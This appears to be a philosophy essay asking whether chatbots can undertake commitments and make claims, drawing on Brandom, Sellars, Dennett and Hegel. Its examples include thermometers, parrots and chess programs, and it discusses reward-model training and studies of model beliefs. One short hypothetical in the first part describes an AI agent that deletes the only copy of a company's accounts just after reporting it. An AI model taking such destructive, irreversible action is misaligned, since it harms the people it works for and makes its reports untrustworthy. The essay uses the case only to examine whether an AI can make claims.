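The comparison is easiest with a single claim, that it is below freezing outside. Suppose a thermometer outside shows −6 °C. A parrot in the hall has learned to say "It's freezing" when it feels a cold draught. A chatbot that can read the figures from a nearby weather station tells the parrot's owner that it is below freezing. The right-hand column describes what a good current chatbot normally does, though not every time.

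| | Thermometer | Parrot | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What produces the response | Liquid contracts in a tube | A draught, after training | Figures from the weather station |
| How reliable is it? | Very | Fairly, unless someone leaves the fridge open | As reliable as the station, and poor without it |
| Does it infer that the birdbath will ice over? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it reject "It's warm enough to leave the geraniums out"? | No | No | Yes |
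| What does it do if someone asks how it knows? | Nothing | It may repeat the phrase | It cites the reading and the time |
| What if there is a heater in the birdbath? | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | It drops the conclusion about ice but keeps the claim about the temperature |
| Does it act on the claim? | No | No, it would fluff up its feathers anyway | It can, if it controls the greenhouse heating |

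The thermometer responds to temperature more reliably than the chatbot does. This matters because, on the view Brandom takes from Sellars in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, an observer must both respond reliably to what is there and have the understanding that a merely reliable responder lacks. The parrot has only the reliable response. The chatbot is much better at inference, but depends on the weather station for its reliable response. Without the station, it is more like someone in a windowless office who knows a great deal about frost. Such a person can still make claims about the weather, usually because somebody has told them what it is like outside.

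The heater is an example of what Brandom considered the hardest problem for computers when he spoke to Frápolli and Wischin in July 2018. Ordinary reasoning is *non-monotonic*, which means that adding a premise can turn a good inference into a bad one. If it is raining, we can infer that the streets will be wet, but not if we add that people have built awnings over them. Adding that it is Tuesday makes no difference. A reasoner has to ignore an enormous number of things that might matter until one of them does. Brandom wasn't sure that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, would be well suited to this. Current chatbots handle the awning example easily, but it is too simple to show that they have solved the general problem.

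They can also follow much longer chains of reasoning. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, for under $3 each on average. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right. The model had found errors in the human solutions, and a parrot that had memorized those solutions would have repeated the errors.

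A pocket calculator's answer will also differ from a wrong answer key, but nobody thinks the calculator is making a claim. Unlike a calculator, the model can work out which operations a problem calls for and discuss an objection to its answer. So the physics result is good evidence that the model can work out what a claim implies. It is weaker evidence about non-monotonic reasoning, because the writer of a well-defined problem has already decided what is relevant.

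The result also doesn't show whether the model behaves like the two-year-old. Suppose an AI agent reports that a folder contains the only copy of a company's accounts, then deletes the folder ten steps later to save space. At that moment, at least, its report has affected its behavior no more than the child's announcement affected hers. One lapse like this wouldn't show that the agent never makes claims, since adults also forget what they have just said. But if it happened most of the time, people would have good reason to treat the agent's reports as signals, even if it was very good at physics.

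### Whether a chatbot is only a tool

Even if a chatbot can do everything the parrot can't, it might still be only a very sophisticated tool. People often speak of a thermometer "saying" that it is −6 °C outside without thinking that it has asserted anything. On the tool view, "the chatbot told me" is the same kind of figure of speech, but people have begun to take it literally because chatbots are so complicated and produce such fluent sentences. On this view, a chatbot cannot undertake a commitment, so the person who uses it remains responsible for any claim based on its output.

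The tool view is quite convincing for an online bookshop's recommendation system. A customer who reads "You will like this" can't discuss the book with the system as she could with a bookseller. The view is less convincing for a chatbot that can answer her follow-up questions and change its recommendation when she objects. A tool can also have commitments. Shareholders use a company to make money, but the company still owes its suppliers. The tool view therefore needs a separate argument that chatbots, unlike companies, can't undertake commitments, because calling them tools doesn't show this.

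Its point about the user is right, but doesn't settle whether the chatbot made a claim. An accountant who relies on a chatbot to find a tax deduction must answer to her client if the deduction is illegal. The same would be true if she had relied on a junior colleague, and nobody would conclude that the colleague had claimed nothing. Her responsibility is therefore compatible with the chatbot having made a claim too. It is also compatible with Sparrow and Flenady's view that only people can be responsible for what machines produce.

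In his 2025 paper, Marchettoni defends nearly the opposite of the tool view. The "space of reasons" in his title is Sellars's phrase for the setting in which people justify what they say and assess what others say. Marchettoni admits any system that can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. He adds that this reopens the debate about transparency, or how far people should be able to understand why an algorithm produced a particular result.

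If a system is a tool, an explanation of its output should say how the machinery produced it, but if it is a participant, people may want its reasons instead. A client who asks the accountant why she rejected an expense wants her reasons, not a description of what happened in her brain. But the reason a chatbot gives may have had nothing to do with its answer. A good reason may still justify the answer, as a proof would justify a mathematician's lucky guess, but if the client wants to hold the chatbot to its reasons, the answer has to depend on them. He could test this without looking inside the network, by showing the chatbot that its reason is false. If it kept the same answer and produced a new reason every time, he would have grounds for thinking that the answer didn't depend on the reasons.

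This kind of test makes Marchettoni's position more useful, because "if it can play" would otherwise leave the main question open. His critics deny that producing the moves amounts to playing, though they don't deny that chatbots produce them.

### Whether regularities can amount to following a rule

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, gives the most direct argument that chatbots are not playing the game of giving and asking for reasons. He relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. If a driver stops at red lights only because her car always stalls there, her behavior fits the rule about red lights, but she isn't following it. According to Sambrotta, a chatbot's output similarly fits the rules of inference because the chatbot has learned statistical patterns in text. In his view, it can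 offer reasons, answer challenges and withdraw claims without grasping these moves as correct or incorrect. He concludes that it simulates assertion and lacks the normative standing to assert anything.

Sambrotta calls a chatbot's outputs "degenerate speech acts". The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can say the right words without performing the act they usually perform. If someone with no authority to marry people conducts a wedding, for instance, the couple may say "I do" but they aren't married. Sambrotta thinks a chatbot's output has the form of an assertion, but there is nobody there to take on the commitment. He also rejects the comparison of chatbots to small children who have learned only part of the practice. He thinks chatbots respond to a different kind of norm, about which words tend to occur together, and so have not grasped the norms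 of inference even in part.

The contrast between children and chatbots depends on how each learns. Sambrotta says that a parent who corrects a child takes her to have undertaken a commitment and to be answerable for it. Developers also use human corrections to train chatbots, but he thinks this is a different kind of training. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, are more optimistic. They treat human feedback as part of what gives language models a normative dimension. They also think Brandom's theory suits the models because it puts linguistic norms before mental content, so one can apply it without deciding whether the models have minds.

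The usual procedure, which Arai and Tsugawa set out, has three steps. People rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. For a single comparison, the training of the reward model tries to make this quantity small:

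−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 0, the quantity is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, it is about 2.13, so training pushes the reward model to change its scores.

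The formula doesn't represent the reason for the preference. The person ranking the answers may have noticed a contradiction, or may just have liked the shorter one. The thumbs-down button has the same problem. This supports Sambrotta's point that correcting output isn't the same as holding a speaker answerable, since someone paid by the hour to rank two answers may not be holding anyone to a commitment.

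A model trained on people's rankings of answers may learn more than which words go together. If people regularly prefer answers that don't contradict themselves, a model that keeps track of what its claims rule out will score better. What it has learned depends on what it can now do, including with examples that nobody ranked. A parent's corrections to a child, like these rankings, fit more than one rule and usually come without an explanation.

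Sambrotta would reply that good performance on new examples is still only more regularity. But human speech also depends on processes that can be described without normative words. Neurons fire when their inputs reach a certain level, and a brain scan doesn't show a neuron following a rule. If a lower-level description like this ruled out commitment, it would rule it out for people too. Sambrotta can't accept that, because he thinks people do follow rules.

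Sambrotta could say instead that people have normative standing and chatbots don't. But for a pragmatist, people have standing because they take part in a practice in which others treat them as committed. The argument is circular if it excludes chatbots from the practice because they have no standing, and says they have no standing because they are not in the practice. Sambrotta is right that fluent output doesn't prove a chatbot is committed, but he hasn't given an independent reason to think it could never be.

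*If God Looked Into AIs* leaves more room for models to qualify. It argues that learning to follow inferential rules takes more than formal training, and that language models can get the right kind of training only to the extent that people hold them accountable for what they produce. If so, being held accountable might help a model acquire the abilities it needs to be committed. But accountability wouldn't be enough by itself, since the dyers could hold their parrot accountable for years without teaching it anything about green.

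### Whether the missing ingredient is consciousness

Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the parrot's failing much as Brandom does. The parrot "knows" when to say "red", but it doesn't know that whatever is red is coloured. Kublikowski grants that AI systems can make inferences and present the consequences of a statement. He considers the objection that a chess program has commitments and entitlements under the rules of the game, and replies that it lacks consciousness. He denies that AI systems have beliefs for the same reason.

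Kublikowski grants that AI systems can infer, so he can't use the parrot against them, and his argument depends on consciousness. Some of his other examples help little because they concern much simpler programs. One is a search engine that completes "y" as "youtube" because users have often typed it, without understanding what they want. Another is Watson, IBM's quiz program. A clue asked for two disciples of Jesus whose names are among the ten most popular for babies and end in the same letter. Watson immediately and correctly answered Matthew and Andrew. A human player thought of James and Judas, then rejected Judas as too unpopular a name. Kublikowski says that Watson could not have reflected in this way, but a current chatbot can easily explain why few parents name a baby Judas.

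Brandom doesn't accept the requirement of consciousness either. He distinguishes *sentience*, the kind of awareness a cat has when it is awake, from *sapience*, which is understanding. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, he adds that sentience is more than the reliable responsiveness that people share with thermostats and land mines. He says that, as far as anyone knows, only living things are sentient. But he told Frápolli and Wischin that sapience doesn't require sentience, and that he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not take part in our discursive practices, in which people make claims and give and ask for reasons.

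Brandom might be wrong about this. Perhaps nothing can be bound unless something matters to it, and perhaps nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing. That would be a serious argument, but anyone making it would have to explain what feeling adds to commitment beyond the ability to draw consequences and respond to criticism. Kublikowski doesn't explain this. He says that consciousness is the difference between people and machines, and he may well be right, but he hasn't shown that commitment depends on consciousness. He also allows that one can speak of "artificial or machine understanding", which makes it less clear what he is denying.

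Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that there is a sharp line between creatures that have sapience and those that do not. To have it, creatures must distinguish what someone is committed to from what she is entitled to, and keep track of how both pass from one claim to another and from one speaker to another. He saw no evidence that apes do this. He thinks certain apes can treat some behaviour as appropriate and some as inappropriate, but that this isn't enough for sapience. In 2018 he already described computers as "second-class members" of our discursive community, because people use them as reporters and draw conclusions from what they report.

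This conceded less than it seems to, because people can do the same with a thermometer. Later in the interview, Brandom said that a computer would also have to judge what it could infer from what we say, given that speakers have different beliefs. Suppose a cook tells a chatbot that her pan is pure copper and asks whether it will melt at 600 °C, because she thinks copper melts at 500 °C. The chatbot should accept that the pan is copper, reject her belief about the melting point, and tell her the pan won't melt. Current chatbots can do this. A thermometer could show her the pan's temperature, and the parrot might say "That's red", but neither could correct her.

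## The chess computer and the difference between predicting and holding to account

People have long credited chess programs with beliefs, even though such programs can't correct anyone's beliefs about copper. Daniel Dennett liked to repeat one chess program designer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the rival's code stated this rule, but anyone who ascribed the belief to the program could predict how it would open a game.

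Dennett built a theory of mind on predictions of this kind, and Brandom discusses it in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*. Both philosophers start with how people treat a thing and use that to explain what the thing is. But Dennett's interpreter predicts what a system will do next, while Brandom's scorekeeper keeps track of what it has committed itself to.

### Dennett's three steps

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett set out three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works it out from the state of the circuits, which is possible only in principle. Someone who takes the *design stance* relies on how the program is meant to work, but the best programs were already too complicated for that by 1971. A human opponent does better to take the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it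 ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In chess, the opponent works out which move is best, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expects the computer to play it.

As Brandom reads him, Dennett gets from this strategy to a theory of mind in three steps. First, he says what it is to adopt the intentional stance towards something. Then he says that adopting it is appropriate when it gives people predictions they could not in practice get otherwise. Finally, he defines an intentional system as anything towards which the stance is appropriate, so he never has to look inside the system for its beliefs.

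According to the resulting view, called interpretationism, to have beliefs is to be best interpreted as having them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example that the hypothesis that people are rational and have beliefs and desires explains their behaviour well, while the same hypothesis does not help explain what apples do. The paper then considers language models that produce new names and use them to refer to things. It argues that this behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the models than by describing how they work. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that the models have these mental states.

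Brandom approves of the order of explanation, and his own account of understanding can sound just like Dennett's. Brandom (1993) wrote that we treat something as sapient insofar as we explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires that constitute reasons for it. Dennett has an advantage in his second step. Critics accuse Brandom of circularity when he says that attributions have to be proper, but Dennett can say that an attribution is appropriate if the predictions come true, which anyone can wait and check.

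### What a system ought to do and what it will do

Suppose a player credits a chess program with wanting to keep its queen and believing that her bishop is attacking it. It follows that the program ought to move the queen, shield it or take the bishop. Brandom points out that nothing follows yet about what the program *will* do. To predict its move, the player must also assume that the program does what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. That assumption is safe for a strong program but not for an eight-year-old opponent, who may want to keep his queen just as much.

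On Brandom's analysis, the intentional stance combines a normative ascription with an assumption about rationality. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is already normative, because it implies what would be reasonable for the system to do, but predicting what it will do also requires assuming that it is rational enough to do it. Dennett could reply that nobody would have grounds for ascribing beliefs to a system that hardly ever acted on them. That is right about the system's behaviour as a whole, but a system can fail to act on its beliefs and desires many times and still have them. When the child leaves his queen where it is, we don't conclude that he had stopped wanting to keep it.

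In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) in effect measured how safe the extra assumption is for language models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 separate answers. Three were probability estimates, and thirteen were yes-or-no decisions that depended on the probability, such as whether to send the patient for a test.

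They then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number, z, which lies between 0 and 1 and which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a decision j, their formula is:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = αⱼ + βⱼ ln[z / (1 − z)]

Here p is the probability that the model answers yes, and the data determine α and β for each kind of question. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, a model will answer yes half the time when its degree of belief is one third, and nine times out of ten when it is 0.6. The larger β is, the more closely the model's decisions follow its degree of belief. With a very large β, the model almost always answers yes above a certain threshold and no below it, while with a β close to zero, its decisions have little to do with what it supposedly believes. A predictor can therefore estimate the assumption that Brandom says she has to add.

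Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose decisions depended only weakly on z. The intentional stance therefore works well on current models, at least for single yes-or-no decisions. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. Brandom could also accept it without settling whether the models are committed to anything.

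### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a belief or a sentence is about something. A map's intentionality is *derivative*, because the map is about a town only thanks to the people who draw and read it. *Original* intentionality would not depend on outside interpreters. If a chess program has beliefs only because people find it useful to interpret it that way, the intentionality of those beliefs seems derivative too.

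Brandom distinguishes simple intentional systems, which others can interpret, from interpreting intentional systems, which can also take up the intentional stance themselves. A chess program seems to be a simple system and its opponent an interpreting one. But if all meaning came from interpreters, the opponent's thoughts would need an interpreter too, as would that interpreter's thoughts, and so on, so no one's thoughts would have meaning of their own.

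A chess program traditionally searches for a move by assuming that its opponent will choose her best reply, which is a simple version of Dennett's strategy. When she blunders, the program calculates again from the new position. It can treat a move as unexpected or reject it as illegal, but it cannot treat a legal move as one she owed it an explanation for. If Brandom's interpreters did no more than this, they would only be predicting each other.

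John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, ends the regress in the individual mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he holds that human thought has intrinsic intentionality, which brains produce. Words and maps get theirs from people. Other things can only be described as if they had it, as when we say that water running downhill is looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Searle argues that if fitting such a description were enough to have a mind, everything would have one.

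Dennett can answer the water example, because gravity already predicts where the water will go and talk of its desires adds nothing. He has more difficulty answering the idea behind the example, that a description's usefulness depends partly on the people using it. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, tries to account for that idea without grounding intentionality in the brain as Searle does. People can describe nearly anything as having beliefs, including thermostats, but Lauer holds that a being has genuine intentionality only if its practices essentially require such a description. The being must also understand meaning, not just display it as a book does.

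Brandom's own solution is that only communities have original intentionality. Their members interpret one another, so they need no outside interpreter, and no member has to have meaningful states before the others do. This is circular in the way that paper money is, which may well be harmless. It also explains more than Searle's solution does. Calling a brain state intrinsically meaningful doesn't explain how it can be correct or incorrect, whereas people who correct each other at least draw that distinction.

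If Searle is right, a chatbot's words mean something only to its users, however they treat it. On Brandom's view, a chatbot could share in original intentionality, but only as a member of a community of people or, conceivably, of other models. It would not be enough for members to interpret the chatbot's words, since they also interpret maps, which have no original intentionality.

Dennett thinks nothing has original intentionality, not even people. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he describes a "two-bitser", a device in a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Somebody ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which the device can't distinguish from quarters. It responds exactly as before, but accepting a quarter is now a mistake, because what its response means depends on the job it has. Dennett thinks the meaning of human beliefs also depends on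 a job, one that natural selection gave us. The regress ends there, because natural selection has no beliefs to explain.

Dennett applied this to Brandom in *The Evolution of "Why?"* (2010), an essay on *Making It Explicit*. He shares much of Brandom's outlook but thinks the book begins too late, with communities whose members already ask each other for reasons. He wants to know how such communities arose. He thinks reasons existed in nature long before anyone could state one. One of his favourite examples is the cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do this, since it will get more food, but it doesn't know what the reason is.

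It is fair to ask for this history, which Brandom doesn't supply. But a cuckoo's reasons provide only one kind of standard. A cuckoo chick that leaves the other eggs in the nest has failed by that standard, as a vending machine fails when it accepts a washer, but neither has broken a commitment. Evolution may explain why our ancestors began to hold each other to what they said, but it wouldn't follow that holding someone to a claim is just a way of predicting her.

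### One contradiction, two responses

A chess player asks a chatbot whether a king and rook can usually beat a king and bishop when there are no pawns left. It correctly says that this ending is normally a draw. Half an hour later, in the same conversation, she shows it a position from one of her games. The chatbot advises her to exchange the last pawns because she will then have a rook against a bishop and should win easily.

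If she is only trying to predict the chatbot, she now reconsiders her assumption that it believes this ending is a draw. It may have changed its mind. It may have no settled belief about the ending, so its answer depends on whether she asks a general question or shows it a game. Or it may believe that the ending is drawn but want to encourage her. She can test each explanation against its later answers and keep the one that predicts them best. She then has nothing left to put right, because she was using the first answer only as evidence about the chatbot.

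If she is keeping score, she leaves both commitments in place, as the tourist did over the museum's opening hours, and asks the chatbot which one it stands by. It could retract the advice or defend it by pointing to an exception. The side with the bishop can lose if its king is trapped in a corner of the same colour as the bishop's squares. If the opponent's king is heading for such a corner, the advice may be sound, and the word "normally" in the first answer allowed for such exceptions.

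In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The predictor is in the detective's position, so a surprising answer shows that she was wrong about the chatbot. For the scorekeeper, the chatbot's earlier claim works more like the shopping list, though she can still misread the claim, for instance by overlooking the word "normally".

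The table compares the two responses to several versions of the conversation.

| What the chatbot does | The predictor | The scorekeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the ending a draw | Expects it to say so again | Holds it to the claim and what follows from it |
| Later calls the same ending an easy win | Revises the beliefs she ascribed | Leaves both commitments standing and asks for a retraction or a reason |
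| Explains that the opponent's king will be in the wrong corner | Ascribes a more detailed belief | Checks the position and, if it is right, drops the complaint |
| Withdraws the advice, as it does whenever anyone objects | Learns almost nothing | Takes the advice off the score but still lacks a reason |
| Calls the ending an easy win every time | Is content, since she can predict it perfectly | Objects that it has no entitlement to the claim |
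| Says "draw" at random seven times in ten | Predicts "draw" with 70 per cent confidence | Has a fresh complaint whenever it contradicts itself |

In practice, the predictor and the scorekeeper would often do the same thing. Neither would exchange the pawns straight after the contradiction, and both would be satisfied by the explanation about the corner. They differ over faults that are easy to predict. If a chatbot is always wrong about rook endings in the same way, its errors confirm the predictor's theory of it, but the scorekeeper has as much reason to complain as if she hadn't expected them.

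The row about withdrawing the advice also shows why you can't always tell from a transcript which attitude a user has. She may type "Are you sure?" because she has learned that this usually produces a different answer, much as people shake a vending machine. Or she may be holding the chatbot to its word, in which case an unexplained change of answer won't satisfy her, because she wanted to know which claim it could defend.

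Sometimes a speaker has to go and look before they can give a reason. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs, in the spirit of the intentional stance. But he points out that a simple chatbot can't look in a pot and report whether it is full of water, so it can't take full part in the human practice of telling the truth. He thinks people can be less cautious with the word "belief" as systems gain more ways of finding things out. The chess player's chatbot is fairly well placed to check its claim, because computers have solved every position with as few pieces as this one, and a chatbot with access to the resulting database could look up the answer.

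Smolin and Wilder discuss a numerical contradiction in which a model gives an event a 60 per cent probability, then turns down a bet on it at 2:1. If the bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't, the model has refused an average gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The statistical method can fit a higher threshold for questions phrased as bets instead of counting this as a fault. Weaker models do often need more confidence to bet than to make an equivalent decision, though the effect is largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make such caution rational. A scorekeeper would want the model to give that reason, and would then expect it to be equally cautious about the next bet.

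### Whether the scorekeeper is only an observer

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom's scorekeeper is this involved in the conversation. In *From Kant to Hegel* (2000), he argued that Brandom's hearer attributes claims to a speaker and compares them with her own views, which a third person could do without joining in. On Habermas's account, a speaker addresses a claim to someone and expects her to accept or reject it. A scorekeeper who owes the speaker no answer would be more like a juror listening to two lawyers than either lawyer.

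Habermas also doubted that Brandom, who starts from social practices, could explain how concepts are objective. In his reply, *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom called that doubt understandable. Lauer uses chess, among other examples, to explain why the problem is serious. Chess players keep score in the sense that they track how each move changes what they may do next, but a chess move is never true or false, so keeping score is not enough to make a move a claim. Brandom has to add a good deal more before his players are talking about anything. Lauer thinks he can, provided he accepts two points of view that cannot be reduced to one: that of an agent who interprets others from inside the practice, and that of an observer who describes it from outside.

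Habermas is right that keeping score doesn't require taking part. A historian can find that a Victorian politician was committed to free trade in March and to tariffs in May, and can work out what followed from each speech, but she can't get him to retract either commitment. If attributing a commitment involved no more than this, the scorekeeper would indeed be just an observer who used unusual terms.

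But the charge is much weaker against Brandom's scorekeepers, because they also challenge each other and stop taking the word of people who can't answer. It still limits whose attitudes could affect whether a chatbot is committed. A researcher who marks the contradictions in a million stored conversations is in the historian's position, however careful she is. The chess player who asked the chatbot which claim it stood by is not in that position, because the chatbot can still answer her and she can act on what it says.

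### Quasi-beliefs, and what each view costs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing the corresponding belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only introducing a new word, which lets him explain what a model does without claiming that it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has a quasi-belief about the flat's shape.

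One could similarly say that a chatbot has a quasi-commitment whenever people can sensibly treat it as committed. The prefix would be less useful here than it is for Chalmers, who needs it because a system might be interpretable as believing something without believing it. According to the bold version of pragmatism, there is no such gap between being treated as committed and being committed. Anyone who says that chatbots have only quasi-commitments has to say what else a real commitment requires, which means giving up the bold version.

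Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be much use. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, so he prefers to speak of predictions that depend heavily on context. Chalmers anticipates a complaint like this and replies that a core of consistency is enough. Scorekeepers can already handle the villain, because people don't treat an actor's lines as his own commitments, but they face the difficulty that the helpful assistant may also be a role.

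Instability causes another problem when a user returns the next day. Chalmers identifies the thing she talks to with a thread of conversation held together by its memory, which would make Tuesday's chatbot a different thing from Monday's unless the memory carries over. In a related test, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A predictor can treat Monday's answer as weaker evidence about Tuesday's, but a scorekeeper can't partly hold someone to a claim, so she has to decide whether Tuesday's chatbot must answer for what Monday's said.

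Critics of interpretationism usually complain that it is too generous. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use a more demanding approach that considers a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Dennett has sometimes made beliefs sound even less substantial. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* quotes his 1987 sketch of a consensus among philosophers that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though in practice we have to talk about them. By 1991, in *Real Patterns*, he was defending beliefs as patterns that exist in behaviour whether or not anyone notices them.

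It is easier to have beliefs on the interpretationist view than to have commitments on Brandom's. The chess program has beliefs on the interpretationist view because its opponents predict its moves best by attributing goals to it. It has no commitments on Brandom's view, since it can neither give a reason for a move nor ask for one. But a speaker who can do both acquires a particular commitment more easily than a particular belief. Someone whose answers about rook endings depend on how the question is phrased may have no definite belief about them, because no belief would predict what he says. He can still be committed to two incompatible claims about them, because he has made both. A chatbot that can give and ask for reasons, but does it badly, would be in the same position. It would have fewer beliefs than a more consistent model and more commitments that it had failed to keep.

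So evidence for one view doesn't automatically support the other. If Smolin and Wilder's method predicted every answer a model gave, that would strengthen the interpretationist's case that the model has beliefs, but it wouldn't show that anyone had held the model to a claim. A model's contradictions count against ascribing a definite belief to it, but they are also what its users would have to hold it responsible for.

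## The master, the servant and whether recognition must run both ways

Users could hold a model responsible for its contradictions without the model ever holding them responsible for anything. In his later work, Brandom argues that commitments can't arise from one side alone. He takes the idea from G. W. F. Hegel, the German philosopher who published the *Phenomenology of Spirit* in 1807. For Hegel, to recognise someone is to treat them in practice as able to undertake commitments and answer for them, partly by giving reasons. In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom (1999) argued that people become subjects of commitments only when those they recognise also recognise them. If he is right, users can't give a chatbot commitments just by recognising it, because the chatbot must also recognise them.

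### The chess player and the judges he chooses

The standing of Brandom's chess player depends on people whose judgement he respects, and he chooses those people. If he respects anyone who can finish a game without an illegal move, he will soon find someone who thinks he plays well. If he respects only grandmasters, he may never find one who thinks so. But once he has chosen his judges, he has to accept their verdict.

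The example is slightly awkward because strength at chess is also a matter of results. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster without looking up to any of them. A player who wants the respect of grandmasters and never gets it has failed by a standard he chose. The program can't fail in that way, however badly it plays, because it hasn't set itself a standard.

Brandom uses the same division of authority to solve a problem about commitments that he finds in Immanuel Kant. Kant held that a person is bound only by rules she has accepted. But if she also decided what counted as keeping them, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and she wouldn't have bound herself to anything. Suppose a woman tells a friend, "I promise to drive you to the airport." Nobody else could have made that promise for her. But once she has made it, she can't decide that a lift to the bus stop is enough.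 Other people hold her to the promise, though they can't decide arbitrarily what it commits her to either.

On this account, a speaker is committed only if she acknowledges the commitment and others attribute it to her. That seems stricter than the view in *Making It Explicit*, on which she only has to do something that makes the attribution proper. The drunk man who took the queen's shilling hadn't acknowledged joining the army in any ordinary sense. Brandom could say that pocketing the coin counted as acknowledgement, but then acknowledging a commitment requires very little.

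If the stricter view is correct, users can supply only one of the two attitudes. Suppose a chatbot says it will keep its answers under a hundred words. Its user can hold it to that, and can object if it leaves the headings out of the count, but she can't acknowledge the commitment on its behalf. A chatbot that shortens its next answer and apologises for the last one behaves outwardly like a person who acknowledges a commitment. For Brandom, a further question is whether the chatbot treats the user as having the authority to hold it to its word.

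### Why the master gets so little from his servant

In Hegel's story, two people meet who each want recognition as free and independent but don't want to give it in return. They fight until one gives in to save his life and becomes the other's servant. In *The Structure of Desire and Recognition*, a lecture on Hegel, Brandom treats this fight as an extreme example of how people ordinarily make a commitment part of who they are, which is by being willing to give something up for it. A samurai might give up his life for his code, but more often people give up another commitment or something they were entitled to.

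The servant obeys the winner and calls him master, but the winner thinks the servant's opinion is worthless, so by his own standards he still lacks the recognition he wanted. If the servant called him a coward, he wouldn't accept that as a verdict on his character, so he can't consistently accept the servant's praise as one. The chess player would be no better off if the only people who admired his play were people whose judgement of chess he despised.

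The servant's recognition of the master fails because the master has denied him the authority to judge, even though the servant may be an excellent judge of character. Someone's recognition is worth having only if the person receiving it accepts that it could properly have been withheld, and the master doesn't accept this. *Précis of A Spirit of Trust* (Brandom, 2020) uses "fetishism" to mean mistaking something people have produced for an objective feature of the world. The master makes this mistake if he thinks his authority is an objective feature of him, like his height.

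A user who regards her chatbot as a mere tool is in the master's position when it praises her. If it tells her that her poem is superb, she may enjoy hearing it, but the praise doesn't change her standing as a poet, because she doesn't accept the chatbot as a judge of poetry.

Now suppose a user recognises a chatbot, but it doesn't recognise her. This time the chatbot is in the master's position, and its standing would be empty for the same reason as his, because it hasn't accepted anyone as entitled to confer that standing. The master could fix this by recognising his servant, but he refuses to. A chatbot may be unable to recognise anyone, and users can't fix this for it by changing their own attitudes.

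### From recognising each other to recognising oneself

Brandom also offers a formal argument to help explain Hegel's claim that nobody can be self-conscious alone. In this argument, being self-conscious means recognising oneself, that is, treating oneself as someone who can have commitments, and Brandom denies that it is "a kind of inner glow".

The argument relies on three properties of relations. A relation is *symmetric* if it always runs both ways, as with "is married to". It is *transitive* if, whenever it holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c, as with "is taller than". It is *reflexive* if everyone stands in it to themselves, as with "is the same age as". Suppose recognition is symmetric and transitive, and let "x R y" mean "x recognises y".

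1. Ann R Ben. This is the starting point.
2. Ben R Ann, because recognition is symmetric.
3. If Ann R Ben and Ben R Ann, then Ann R Ann, because recognition is transitive.
4. So Ann R Ann: she recognises herself.

The third step is valid because transitivity applies to any three places in a chain, even when the same person fills the first and the last. The argument works only if Ann recognises somebody.

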